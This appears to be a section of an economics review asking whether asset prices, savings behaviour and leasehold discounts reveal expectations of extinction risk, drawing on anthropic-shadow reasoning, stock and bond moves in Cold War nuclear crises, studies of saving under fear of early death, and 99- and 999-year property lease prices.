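Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning ignores survival itself as evidence. Survivors of a dangerous past do tend to have misleadingly calm records, but few survive such a past, so a long survival suggests that the danger was low. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel.

To see how, suppose there are a million planets where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per million years, and a million where it is 1 in 11. Each eruption again leaves a 10% chance of survival. After 11 million years:

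| | Chance of 1 in 2 | Chance of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets that still have people | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Of these, planets with exactly one past eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

Among planets that still have people, about 39% of the dangerous ones have a record of one eruption, against 10% of the safer ones. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But people are 280 times as likely to survive on a safer planet. Someone who finds one eruption in 11 million years can therefore trust her record, because she is about 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet, where the chance really is 1 in 11, as on a dangerous one.

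Thomas also explains why ordinary survivorship bias is a poor guide here. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack, because he chose them for being alive. If he had chosen ten young people and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Similarly, an investor who studies the American market because it survived learns little from its long survival about how safe markets are. She would learn much more by following every market that was open in 1921.

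The disagreement is about which of these cases humanity resembles. Thomas imagines a Martian historian who was never at risk from eruptions on Earth. She can clearly count Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. Thomas argues that a human historian who knows the same facts has no reason to reach a different conclusion just because he is human. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to treat this kind of evidence. Someone could object that a person's own existence should never count as evidence, because nobody could have observed the alternative, in which case the second row of the table is irrelevant and the shadow returns. Thomas's position is more persuasive, because a person on one of these planets who ignored her own survival would pay far too much to move to another.

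The choice doesn't always matter much. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the ages of planets to estimate how often a cosmic disaster might destroy everything in our region of space, a method meant to avoid the shadow. They concluded that such disasters are probably at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas finds that simply counting the years since the Big Bang gives an average gap of at least 4.5 billion years.

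### Twentieth-century odds and AI

A calm past would be weak evidence about the risk from AI even if Thomas is right. He cites a 2019 estimate of the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be about a million times more likely if that risk were one in 100 million a year than if it were 7 in 100,000. But there was no advanced AI in those years, so we can learn almost nothing from them about its dangers. Ćirković and colleagues likewise say that deep history is generally of little help in assessing hazards people have created, and Thomas says there is little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

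Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. If they had carried a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have had a 67% chance of lasting this long. Its survival is therefore only 1.5 times as likely with no risk as with a 0.5% yearly risk. Survival is much stronger evidence against a 5% yearly risk, which humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving. Surviving five years of a new kind of AI with the same 5% yearly risk would be far weaker evidence, since the chance of doing so would be 77%.

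Barro's disaster rate of 1.7% a year is an estimate for twentieth-century wars and depressions. Adding any collapses that were bad enough to stop people from keeping statistics would improve that estimate, but it still wouldn't cover an AI takeover or human extinction. Anyone who uses the 1.7% for AI is assuming that a new danger is as common as the old ones.

Ćirković and colleagues point out that evidence from outside Earth's history can help estimate extinction risk. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by looking for ones that might hit us, without relying on the crater record. For AI, the nearest equivalent is testing current systems and studying their failures, but nobody knows how to turn the results into a yearly chance of extinction. One investor could put that chance at 0.01% and another at 1%, and historical returns would give neither much reason to revise their estimate.

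## Stock and bond prices in the Cold War nuclear crises

Markets came closest to a test of extreme danger during the Cold War, when investors repeatedly had to value shares while the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons. Nuclear war would not necessarily cause human extinction, and most Americans in the early 1960s didn't expect it to. These crises therefore show how investors price a terrible war that some of them would survive, and are a much weaker guide to how they would price extinction.

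### October 1962

President Kennedy learned in mid-October 1962 that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. Investors heard only rumours until 7 p.m. on Monday 22 October, when he announced a naval blockade on television and said he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. The table combines daily changes in the S&P index from Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, and Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*:

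| Trading day | News since the previous close | Change in US shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 23 October | Kennedy's address | −2.7% |
| Wednesday 24 October | Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promises no rash decisions | +3.2% |
| Monday 29 October | Khrushchev agrees to remove the missiles | +2.2% |

By Wednesday's close, shares were about half a percent higher than before the address, although the danger was far from over. On Saturday 27 October, when the stock exchange was closed, the captain of a Soviet submarine thought he was under attack and ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, but investors did not know about it.

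Finer (2021) reports in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, a doctoral dissertation on the crisis, that Treasury yields barely moved after the address. The yield on a four-week Treasury bill fell by about 0.005 percentage points. Commodity prices jumped for two days, mostly because of food, and then drifted down. The gold price is of little help in measuring investors' reaction because governments were holding it close to $35 an ounce.

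The calm in Treasury bills is harder to explain than the calm in shares. Suppose an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to investors after a war. If they expected to survive and the Treasury to pay in full, a 1% chance of war within four weeks would raise the bill's price by 3%. The actual rise was about 0.0004%. Either investors saw almost no danger, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in shares, or they doubted that the government would still pay, as Barro suggested about nuclear war in general. If they expected a 50% chance of survival and to get half their money back, these risks would cancel out the dollar's higher value after a war, and the bill's price wouldn't move however likely war became.

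### The United States, Canada and Mexico

Burdekin and Siklos collected daily share prices from the United States, Canada and Mexico, partly by hand from old newspapers. The fall in American shares on 23 October was the third largest of 1962, after falls of 6.7% on 28 May and 3.6% on 4 June. Canadian shares fell by 1.8%, and they fell further on eleven other days in the early 1960s. Mexican shares rose slightly.

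The two economists also used a statistical test for dates when the behaviour of returns changed. With American data from 1962 alone, they found breaks on 23 October and 14 November. With data up to the end of 1965, they found only one, on 14 June 1962, four months before the crisis. Of 38 individual American companies, 24 had no break. These results are weak evidence that the crisis changed how the market behaved.

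Burdekin and Siklos get a stronger result from the worst 1% of returns. They measure uncertainty by how extreme American share returns have been over three days. Among these worst returns, a one-unit rise in the measure is associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points lower in the United States and Mexico, and 1.3 points lower in Canada. In the worst 10%, the difference is only 0.3 to 0.4 points. They conclude that the crisis made uncertainty more damaging on the market's worst days.

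That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The estimates cover 1962 to 1965 and use about 550 days in each country, so the worst 1% is only five or six days. In the United States, 23 October was one of the market's worst days, but so were several unrelated to Cuba. In Mexico, none of the crisis days was among the twenty worst. The result may show only that bad days are worse when markets are already volatile. A more direct estimate in the same paper, which allows for changes in volatility, puts American returns about 0.4 percentage points a day lower during the crisis, or roughly 3.4% over its nine trading days.

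### Firms near likely targets

A stock index can fall on news of a nuclear crisis for many reasons, including the prospect of higher taxes, a recession or a long conventional war. Comparing companies can help isolate the effect of the fear of nuclear attack.

Two hypothetical companies, one in Manhattan and the other in a small Ohio town, have shares that would each be worth $100 in peacetime. Investors see a 2% chance of nuclear war. If the war would kill everyone, both shares and a safe bond lose 2% of their value, so comparing their prices doesn't reveal the risk. If people would survive the war, but the Manhattan company would lose 90% of its value and the Ohio company 40%, the shares are worth $98.20 and $99.20, leaving aside how much survivors would need the money. This gap of about 1% exists only because investors think the Ohio shares would still be worth owning after the war.

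Finer looked for such a gap among 601 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Using old annual reports to locate their headquarters, he compared the 387 based in the ten most populous metropolitan areas with the 214 based elsewhere. Secret war games run for the National Security Council had predicted that the Soviet Union would attack large cities, and the public expected the same. In a 1951 Gallup poll, Americans named New York in particular as an early target.

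On 23 October, shares in the big-city companies did 0.73 percentage points worse than shares in similar companies elsewhere. Finer's comparison allows for each company's industry and for how its shares usually respond to the market. The day before, when shares fell on rumours, there was almost no difference.

The 0.73-point gap probably understates how much exposure to attack mattered, because a company's factories and customers may be far from its head office. The gap was 0.99 points among the larger half of the companies and 0.30 points among the smaller half, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. Finer suggests that investors already knew where the larger companies were and hadn't looked up the smaller ones.

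To check whether the gap could be a coincidence, Finer randomly shuffled the companies between the two groups 1,000 times, and never got a gap as large. He also calculated the gap on 1,000 trading days around the crisis, and 23 October had the largest.

Some details fit a fear of attack better than others. Companies in Florida and Texas, close to Cuba, did especially badly, though only six of the companies were in Florida. Companies in states with many missile and bomber bases did no worse than average, even though those bases were hit hard in the war games. But there were only ten such companies, and investors may not have known about the targets.

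The biggest difficulty is the timing. In the simplest version of Finer's estimates, the gap shrank on 24 October but then widened until 8 November, eleven days after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles. It narrowed the next day, after the Pentagon released photographs of them leaving. Investors may have doubted Khrushchev's promise until they saw proof, but the market as a whole had already risen on the news. Big-city companies also tend to do worse than others when the market falls, even without a nuclear crisis. The gap on 23 October is good evidence that some investors were thinking about which cities might be destroyed, but the later movements are much weaker evidence.

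Like the gap between land and share prices, this gap doesn't determine the probability of war. It could mean a 1.5% chance of a war in which big-city companies would lose 50 percentage points more of their value than others, or a 7.3% chance of one in which they would lose 10 points more.

Other differences between companies suggest that investors were also preparing for a long mobilisation. On 23 October, aircraft makers did 4.5% better than the market's fall would predict, and toy makers did 4% worse. Steel and shipbuilding companies did well, while construction and property did badly. These trades make sense if investors expected a war economy, which can function only if customers, tax collectors and a government survive.

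### Whether investors reacted enough

Finer then compared the market's fall with what people said about the danger. In a Gallup poll in early 1963, most Americans put their own chance of surviving a nuclear war at no better than even. But in another survey that December, a majority believed the country could recover, including the wealthier and better-educated people who were more likely to own shares. So investors had some reason to think that shares might still be worth something after a nuclear war.

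At tense moments, almost half of Americans told Gallup that a world war was likely within five years. Finer used the answers of college graduates, as the people most like investors, and estimated that 9% of them thought a nuclear war likely within five years in quiet periods and 19% in tense ones. He converted these shares into probabilities partly by guesswork. He assumed that "likely" meant at least a 50% chance and that a third of people put the chance at zero, then chose a curve to fit the rest. He estimated that the median investor saw a 15% chance of nuclear war within five years in quiet periods and a 25% chance in tense ones.

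Between 1953 and 1965 there were seven crises in which a government at least hinted at using nuclear weapons. If war could begin only during a crisis, these beliefs imply that each had about a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war.

Finer built a disaster model with three levels of tension and looked for values of γ that would reproduce the small moves in shares and bills on 23 October. He assumed that investors had a 50% chance of surviving a nuclear war. His mildest case, a 50% loss of consumption, comes from a 1958 government forecast that labour productivity could recover to half its pre-war level within a year.

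| Fall in survivors' consumption | γ that fits the market's reaction | Fraction of their value that bills keep after a war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 65% |
| 75% | 1.6 | 34% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 14% |

Economists who use fear of disaster to explain the equity premium usually need a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) between 3 and 6. With a γ of 4, as in Barro's model, shares should have fallen much further on 23 October 1962 if investors shared the beliefs reported in the surveys.

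Finer's dissertation offers three possible explanations. Investors may have underreacted, as the title suggests, they may mind risk less than economists assume, or the surveys may not reflect what the people setting prices believed. The third explanation seems at least as likely as underreaction, because a graduate who thinks nuclear war is likely may not own shares, and the probabilities depend heavily on Finer's guess about what people meant by "likely".

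Much of the reaction may also have come before the crisis. In the model, a change from a quiet period to a tense one lowers short-term interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and share prices by about 4.6%, considerably more than the start of the crisis does. American shares had fallen by more than 20% earlier in 1962, while relations with Cuba were getting worse. But that fall coincided with a fight between Kennedy and the steel industry and with tighter monetary policy, and nobody has established how much of it was due to Cuba.

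### Explanations for the calm

Lars Christensen thinks the market judged the risk correctly. In The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened*, he sets out the argument, which City AM reported, that neither government had reason to start a nuclear war because both knew that neither could win, and that investors may have understood this. He adds that the market was "of course right", since no war followed.

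The peaceful ending is poor evidence that the risk of war was very low. If the chance of war had been 10%, the crisis would have ended peacefully nine times out of ten. Christensen also suggests that investors may have understood the danger better than the Kennedy administration did. But neither group knew about the submarine's nuclear torpedo, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an American invasion.

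A reply published by Econlib in August 2017 points out that Christensen and the historians who say war came too close could both be right. If the crisis raised the risk of nuclear war by just 1%, it was one of the worst things ever to happen to the United States. Even a 0.1% chance of a war that kills 10 million people means 10,000 deaths on average, more than three times the toll of the September 11 attacks.

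A 1% chance of a war that would halve share prices lowers a share index by about 0.5%, if a dollar is equally useful with or without a war. Cutler and colleagues calculate that the S&P index moved by an average of 0.56% a day, up or down, between 1941 and 1987, so a trader could not tell a fall caused by the extra danger from an ordinary day's movement.

Another possibility is that nobody could price nuclear war. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) compares how markets behaved in the two world wars and the early Cold War. Finer reports Ferguson's view that investors in 1962 either couldn't work out how a nuclear war would affect the economy or saw no point in acting on it. Burdekin and Siklos similarly point out that a bet on the market's collapse could have paid off only if the trader was about to die, which was also the point of Art Cashin's story. The gap between big-city companies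 and the rest suggests that investors gave nuclear war some thought, but it doesn't show that they priced the whole danger. They could have estimated how the loss of New York would affect their portfolios while ignoring the possibility that nobody would survive.

Christensen also credits the Federal Reserve, which he says began to ease monetary policy when the crisis hit. Easier money can support share prices through a recession or an arms race, but it would do little for a company whose headquarters had been destroyed. Nor can it explain why companies in big cities did worse than others. Total spending in the economy picked up only towards the end of the year, after the missiles had been removed.

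Investors may not have believed that war would happen. The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* describes a more recent version of this attitude, in which people treat each crisis as a chance to buy shares cheaply, a habit that traders in surviving markets tend to learn. Complete disbelief doesn't fit 1962, because shares jumped 3.2% on Khrushchev's letter and another 2.2% when he backed down. These jumps suggest that investors were relieved, though they may have been relieved about taxes and rationing rather than nuclear war.

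The best way to separate these explanations would have been to survey the people who were trading. If fund managers had typically put the odds of nuclear war at one in a thousand on 23 October, the small fall would be expected. If they had typically said one in ten, they either couldn't translate their fear into a price or saw no use in trying. Asking what they expected to own afterwards would help to separate those two cases. Hopes of monetary support should have lowered expected interest rates or raised expected inflation, but the United States had no inflation-linked bonds at the time from which to estimate expected inflation.

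People may also have responded to the risk of nuclear war outside the market. Burdekin and Siklos cite research that found slightly more births than usual in states near Cuba nine months after the missile crisis. The effect was tiny, about 0.2 extra children per thousand women in Florida, but it suggests that some people who couldn't hedge against nuclear war changed how they spent the time they thought they had left.

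### Korea, Berlin and later scares

American shares fell about twice as much after the outbreak of the Korean War as they did after Kennedy's address. North Korea invaded the South on Sunday 25 June 1950, and the S&P index fell 5.4% the next day. It fell another 3.7% on one day later that week, when newspapers reported fears of a long war.

Nuclear war would have been far less destructive in 1950 than in 1962. Ferguson puts the Soviet arsenal at no more than five usable bombs, against 369 American ones, so investors could still imagine a third world war fought mostly with conventional weapons. They expected it to bring inflation, as the Second World War had. They sold American bonds as well as shares, and bought copper-mining companies and, where they could trade it freely, gold. American markets fell modestly and briefly. Neither China's entry into the Korean War that autumn nor Truman's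 dismissal of General MacArthur, who had wanted to use atomic weapons, had much effect on prices.

The size of a fall in share prices is a poor measure of how many lives are at stake. Shares fell by 6.6% after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, more than they did after either the invasion of Korea in 1950 or Kennedy's address in 1962. The theory predicts a smaller fall in 1962 than in 1950 if investors compare shares only with other claims, because the war they feared in 1962 would have left less to own. But the 1962 fall could also have been smaller because Kennedy was only warning of a possible war, whereas the invasion of Korea was a complete surprise and had already started one.

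The Berlin crises offer less evidence. On 19 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of the city, American shares fell by 3.3%. Newspapers blamed the blockade and the prospect of more price controls. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until the following year. In 1961 the danger built up gradually. By Finer's estimates, the share of college graduates who thought nuclear war likely within five years rose from at most 12% in March to at least 19% in May, before that summer's confrontation over the city. Under his model, this should have lowered share prices by several percent, but a fall spread over weeks or months would be nearly impossible to distinguish from normal market movements. Newspaper reports in October 1962 suggest that investors found Cuba more frightening than Berlin, though few panicked about either.

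Finer notes that researchers have largely not studied how nuclear danger affects prices, and some of the most famous episodes would be hard to study. When the United States raised the alert level of its forces in October 1973, investors were also reacting to a war in the Middle East, an oil embargo and Watergate. The worst scares of 1983, a false alarm in the Soviet early-warning system and Soviet fears about a NATO exercise, stayed secret, so investors could not respond to them.

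North Korea provides a cleaner series of events. Burdekin and Siklos cite a study in which South Korean shares reacted significantly to the North's first nuclear test but not to later nuclear news. Investors may have become complacent or correctly learned that a test doesn't mean war. When tensions rose again in August 2017, American shares fell noticeably and East Asian shares fell more. The Econlib post suggests that traders may have feared a break between the United States, Japan and China, which could badly damage the world economy without killing anyone.

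Russia's nuclear threats in 2022 coincided with an invasion, sanctions and soaring energy prices, and the Moscow stock exchange closed for almost a month. A fall in Russian or European shares that year is therefore weak evidence of fear of nuclear war. Russian and Ukrainian shares had also dropped sharply in 2014, as The Market Monetarist noted at the time, over a conflict that few people expected to turn nuclear. To isolate the fear of nuclear war in 2022 prices, a study would need to compare companies near likely targets with similar companies farther away, as Finer did, on days when the threats were the main news.

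## How people save when they expect to die early

Share prices can react to a nuclear crisis within hours, but people who fear a war for years have time to change how much they save. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) cite Gallup polls from the end of 1983 in which 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989, that share had fallen to 29%.

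A 50% chance of such a war over ten years is about 6.7% a year. Someone who gave herself even odds of surviving it would therefore see about a 3.4% chance each year that it would kill her. If she would otherwise have spent 5% of her wealth each year, and γ is 1, she should have spent about 8.4%. Even a tenth of that increase would be worth looking for, because if her wealth equalled five years' income, it would cut her saving by about 1.7% of her income.

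### Fear of nuclear war

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) tested whether Americans save less when nuclear war seems more threatening. He added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for the private saving rate. His measures included the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown, and the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. Every version of the test supported a "large and statistically significant" negative effect of the threat on saving, though Slemrod didn't consider the tests conclusive.

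He was right to be cautious. The Doomsday Clock records what a few editors think and often stays unchanged for years, so several decades of data contain only a handful of separate changes in fear. Taxes, pensions and inflation changed over the same decades and could also have affected saving. *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, by Russett and colleagues (1994), addresses the first problem by adding a long series of opinion polls on nuclear war, and still finds that expectations of war lowered saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. But the polls can't separate the effect of those expectations from the effects of other economic changes at the time.

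Slemrod also compared 19 OECD members in the 1980s and found what Chow and colleagues describe as a suggestive negative correlation: countries that feared nuclear war more tended to save less. The United States had unusually high fear and one of the lowest saving rates among rich countries. With only 19 countries, one or two such countries can produce much of a correlation, and low American saving has many other possible explanations.

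Russett and Slemrod studied individual saving decisions using telephone interviews with 431 Americans in April and October 1990. The more likely people thought nuclear war was, the less likely they were to be saving rather than running down their savings. They were also less likely to have increased their saving or to plan to save more than they already did. These results held after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

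(In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues report the survey and the American long-run results the wrong way round, with greater fear going with more saving. Chow and colleagues had the direction right in their earlier forum post.)

The two extra measures are useful because they track changes in the same person. Someone who has always been gloomy and bad at saving would not necessarily show a drop. But a person who loses her job may become gloomier about everything and also save less, and a recession began between the two rounds of interviews. The sample of 431 is also small. If half the respondents were fearful and half were savers, the share of savers among the fearful would have to differ from the share among the rest by about 9 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A survey this small can detect only large effects, and its estimates of those effects are often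 too high.

### Fear that makes people save more

Even if fear of war did reduce saving, the reason may not have been that people expected to die. Take a woman who earns $60,000 this year and expects to earn $40,000 next year. With a γ of 2, no interest and no impatience, she saves $10,000 so that she can spend $50,000 in each year. Here is how different fears about next year change her plan:

| What she fears | Amount she saves this year |
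|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 |
| A 10% chance that she dies | $8,700 |
| A 10% chance that she loses her savings but keeps her income | $8,700 |
| A 10% chance that her income halves but her savings are safe | $11,900 |
| A 10% chance that she dies and another 10% chance that her income halves | $10,900 |

The second and third rows match because in both cases a saved dollar has a one in ten chance of being useless to her. Americans who expected a nuclear war to kill them and Americans who expected it to destroy their bank would have cut their saving by the same amount. So the Cold War studies can't separate fear of death from fear of losing savings.

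Unlike the expectation of an early death, a threat to income leads people to save more. *Policy Uncertainty and Household Savings* (Giavazzi and McMahon, 2012) found that German households saved significantly more as political uncertainty grew before the 1998 general election. Workers who could work part-time also changed how much they worked. These households expected to survive the election and still have their savings afterwards.

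The woman in the last row of the table sees a 10% chance of dying within a year, but she saves more than a woman with no fears because she is also worried about her income. Many people who worry about AI presumably have both fears. A survey that asked people only how worried they were about AI and how much they saved could therefore find that the worried save more, even if fear of extinction reduces saving as the theory predicts.

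### Changes in personal life expectancy

Illness offers a way to study the fear of death with fewer of these complications. AIDS lowered life expectancy in Malawi, and treatment later raised it. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2024) report that a 35-year-old Malawian man had a 95% chance of living another five years around 1985, less than 86% in 2002, and 96% by 2017, when treatment was widely available. The yearly risk of death for a man at that age therefore fell from about 3% in 2002 to 0.8% in 2017. For his own survival, that is like removing a yearly extinction risk of about 2%.

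Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler studied saving in Malawi, where AIDS treatment reached some areas earlier than others. If saving rises only where treatment has arrived, a nationwide boom or good harvest can't explain the difference. Chow and colleagues summarise the 2018 study as finding that longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. This is much better evidence of cause than the Cold War correlations, but treatment also lets sick people return to work, so some of the extra saving could have come from higher earnings.

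It is also unclear how far Malawians knew that they would live longer. Adults aged 45 and over in a long-running survey put their chance of surviving five years at 46% to 58% on average, when the true figure was 83% to 87%. According to Ciancio and colleagues, they became more pessimistic until about 2013, while survival was improving. The explanation based on longer lives can still hold, but only if pessimism grew less among people near clinics than among people far from them.

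Ciancio and colleagues tried to correct the pessimism. In 2017 they showed older adults in 58 randomly chosen villages short videos about people living longer, then a chart of how many people out of ten, of their own age and sex, could expect to be alive in five and ten years. Residents of 57 other villages saw neither. Because the villages were chosen at random, any later difference between the groups should be due to the videos and chart. The researchers measured beliefs by asking people to put up to ten peanuts on a plate to show how likely an event was.

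A year later, people who had seen the videos gave a healthy person of their age about a 4-point higher chance of surviving five years. Their estimate of their own chance rose by only 0.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. Ciancio and colleagues suggest that people think they know more about their own health than a chart can show, or that they believe their death is in God's hands.

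Chow and colleagues cite an earlier version of the experiment as showing that higher life expectancy directly caused more investment in farming and livestock. If the villagers barely changed their minds about their own survival, expecting to live longer can't explain much of the extra investment. They may have invested more because they expected other people to live longer. The published paper, which is mainly about sexual behaviour, finds something similar. Treated villagers took fewer sexual risks, apparently because they realised that people with HIV were living longer and that a new partner was therefore more likely to be infected.

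People who learn they carry the gene for Huntington's disease have a sharper change in how long they expect to live. Symptoms of this inherited brain disease usually begin between 30 and 50, and most patients die within ten to twenty years of their first movement problems. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey compared people who learned at different ages that they carry the gene. According to Chow and colleagues, those who learned earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Everyone in the comparison has the gene, so the main difference should be whether they knew when deciding on college.

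But people who find out early may differ in other ways. A more severe mutation brings earlier symptoms, and problems with thinking and mood can begin one or two decades before problems with movement. Some students may have dropped out because they were already ill or were looking after a sick parent. *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families* (Vazquez, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,392 people with an affected parent. Of those whose parent fell ill before the age of 25, 81% completed upper-secondary school. Adjusted for age, mutation and other differences, the odds of completing it were 2.35 times as high for people whose parent fell ill at 45 or later, which would raise 81% to about 91%. This ten-point gap in school completion suggests that family illness could explain part of the 30-point gap in college completion, but probably not all of it.

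College is also an unusual kind of saving. People can't leave a degree to their children, and it is of little use if they become too ill to work, so expecting to die early removes most of the reason to get one. Since money in the bank can still pay for nursing care or go to the family, a person with the Huntington's mutation could sensibly skip college and save more money.

The evidence on actual saving in rich countries is weaker. Chow and colleagues cite an American survey by Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle, in which people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less of their income, even among people with similar attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background. But this is a correlation, like the one Russett and Slemrod found, and people who feel unwell may both expect to die sooner and earn less.

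### What carries over to extinction

These studies make it fairly likely that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. The risk of extinction might reduce this investment more than an equal risk of personal death, because extinction leaves no heirs. A mother who learns that she may die early may save less for her own old age but more for her children. If she fears extinction, she has a reason to cut both. The two risks also affect lenders differently, since a bank with a dying customer worries about being repaid, but a lender who expects extinction would rather spend the money himself.

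People learn about their own mortality from test results and funerals, but about extinction from experts who disagree with one another. The villagers in Malawi accepted what a stranger told them about everyone else's survival but hardly applied it to themselves. A person who thinks everyone may die should logically include herself, but people may still exempt themselves.

Chow and colleagues accept that lower saving by individuals need not raise interest rates across an economy. Malawi has about 20 million people and output per person of about 2% of the world average, so it produces roughly one part in 20,000 of world output. Malawians could stop saving without moving any interest rate that bond traders watch. Even in a large country, foreigners who are less afraid can lend to those who want to spend.

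If everyone fears an early death, national saving might fall only a little even when the fear is strong, because higher interest rates would persuade many people to keep saving. The saving rate may therefore be a poor measure of shared fear, and Slemrod's long-run test could have missed part of the effect. He suggested that fear of nuclear war might also influence asset prices and the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates, but he tested only the effect on saving.

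Very few studies look at changes in survival that affect a whole population. Chow and colleagues mention one by Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney on Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953. For each year of life expectancy gained, years of education rose by 3%. People were responding to a real change in survival, but this evidence is again about schooling and doesn't show how saving or interest rates changed.

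### How to test the link directly

An experiment on AI could copy much of the Malawian design. Researchers would recruit households that agreed to share their bank and pension records, because people often don't save what they say they will. They would ask each household for separate probabilities of extinction, a takeover that people survive, losing a job to AI and getting much richer. Half the households, chosen at random, would then see forecasts of extinction risk, and all of them would answer the same questions again two weeks and a year later. If the forecasts also changed beliefs about job losses, the researchers would know that people's fears of extinction and job loss were linked.

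Parents who feared only their own deaths would still want to leave money to their children. If parents reduce their saving about as much as childless people do after seeing the forecasts, they are probably responding to the risk of extinction itself.

The experiment would need about 6,400 households in each group, or 30 times as many people in total as Russett and Slemrod had. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the forecasts lower saving by 1% of income on average and the standard deviation of saving rates across households is 20% of income. They should also recruit many more wealthy households than a normal survey would, since a typical household's savings are too small to affect a bond price much.

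## Discount rates in 99-year and 999-year property leases

Many households own a home, a claim that will outlast everyone alive today. In England, Wales and Singapore, people can buy a home as a freehold, which lasts for ever, or as a leasehold, which lasts for a fixed term, often 99, 125 or 999 years. A leaseholder pays nearly all of the cost at the start and can then live in the home, let it or sell the remaining years. When the term ends, the home goes back to the freeholder, which may be a property company or an Oxford college, and in Singapore is usually the state.

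Suppose two identical flats are for sale in the same building, one freehold at £300,000 and the other on a 99-year lease at £255,000. Both provide the same housing for 99 years, so the extra £45,000 buys only the housing from year 100 onwards. A 30-year-old who pays it would be 129 by then, so she presumably cares about her heirs or expects to resell to somebody who will also pay for that later housing.

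### From a price gap to a discount rate

Let D be the yearly rent the flat could earn today, g the growth rate of rents, and r the yearly rate at which buyers discount future rents, including any premium for risk. A rent due in t years is then worth D × e^(−(r − g)t) today. Adding up these values for all future years gives the price of the freehold:

freehold = D ÷ (r − g)

After T years the same endless stream of rents begins again, starting from a rent that is e^(gT) times as high. Its value has to be discounted over T years, which multiplies it by e^(−rT):

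value today of all rents after year T = e^(−(r − g)T) × D ÷ (r − g)

The lease lacks exactly these rents, so the gap between the two prices, as a fraction of the freehold price, is:

gap = e^(−(r − g)T)

The rent cancels out, so anyone who observes the gap can work out r − g without knowing the flat's rent. If r − g is 1.9%, the gap on a 99-year lease is about 15%, as in the example. If r − g is 5.8%, the gap is only 0.3%, or about £1,000 on a £300,000 flat.

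Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, estimate that housing has returned at least 6.5% a year after inflation and costs, and that real rents have grown by at most about 0.7% a year. The difference, 5.8%, is the discount rate net of rent growth that most economists would have predicted. At that rate, buyers should pay almost the same for a flat with a 99-year lease as for one they would own forever.

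### The gaps in England, Wales and Singapore

Giglio and colleagues tested this with Land Registry records of almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013. They compared flats sold in the same month and the same small postcode area, and adjusted for size, age, condition, heating, parking and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the middle of each range:

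| Years left on the lease | Observed gap to a freehold | Gap if r − g is 1.9% | Gap if r − g is 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 100–124 | 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 125–149 | 8% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 150–300 | 3% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 700 or more | About zero | About zero | About zero |

The pattern in Singapore is similar. Among about 380,000 private sales from 1995 to 2013, flats and houses with 96 to 100 years left on their leases sold for 11.8% less than comparable freeholds, and those with 71 to 85 years left sold for 24% less. Properties with more than 800 years left sold for about the same as freeholds.

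Giglio and colleagues used rents to check whether flats on shorter leases might be worse in ways that the records don't capture. Worse flats should rent for less, since tenants care about the quality of a flat but not how long its owner's lease runs. Across about 29,000 London rental listings, they found no systematic difference in rent by length of lease. They also found that leasehold and freehold owners had similar incomes and families, and that leaseholds took only slightly longer to sell.

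With rents growing at 0.7% a year, a net rate of 1.9% means buyers discount rents more than a century away at about 2.6% a year. A later paper, *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021), puts the average return on housing at around 6%. That average covers rents at all dates, so buyers must discount near rents at more than 6% to offset the lower rate on distant ones. The paper's explanation is that near rents are riskier. In the five countries with data, real house prices fell by about 30% during the First World War, but economies partly recover from disasters, and rents due a century later come after the recovery.

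### Other evidence from London and Singapore

Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt (2017), in *The Time Value of Housing*, studied London leases sold between 1987 and 1992. Like a separate group of researchers who studied London in a different decade, they found that discount rates fall as the time horizon lengthens and are low in the long run.

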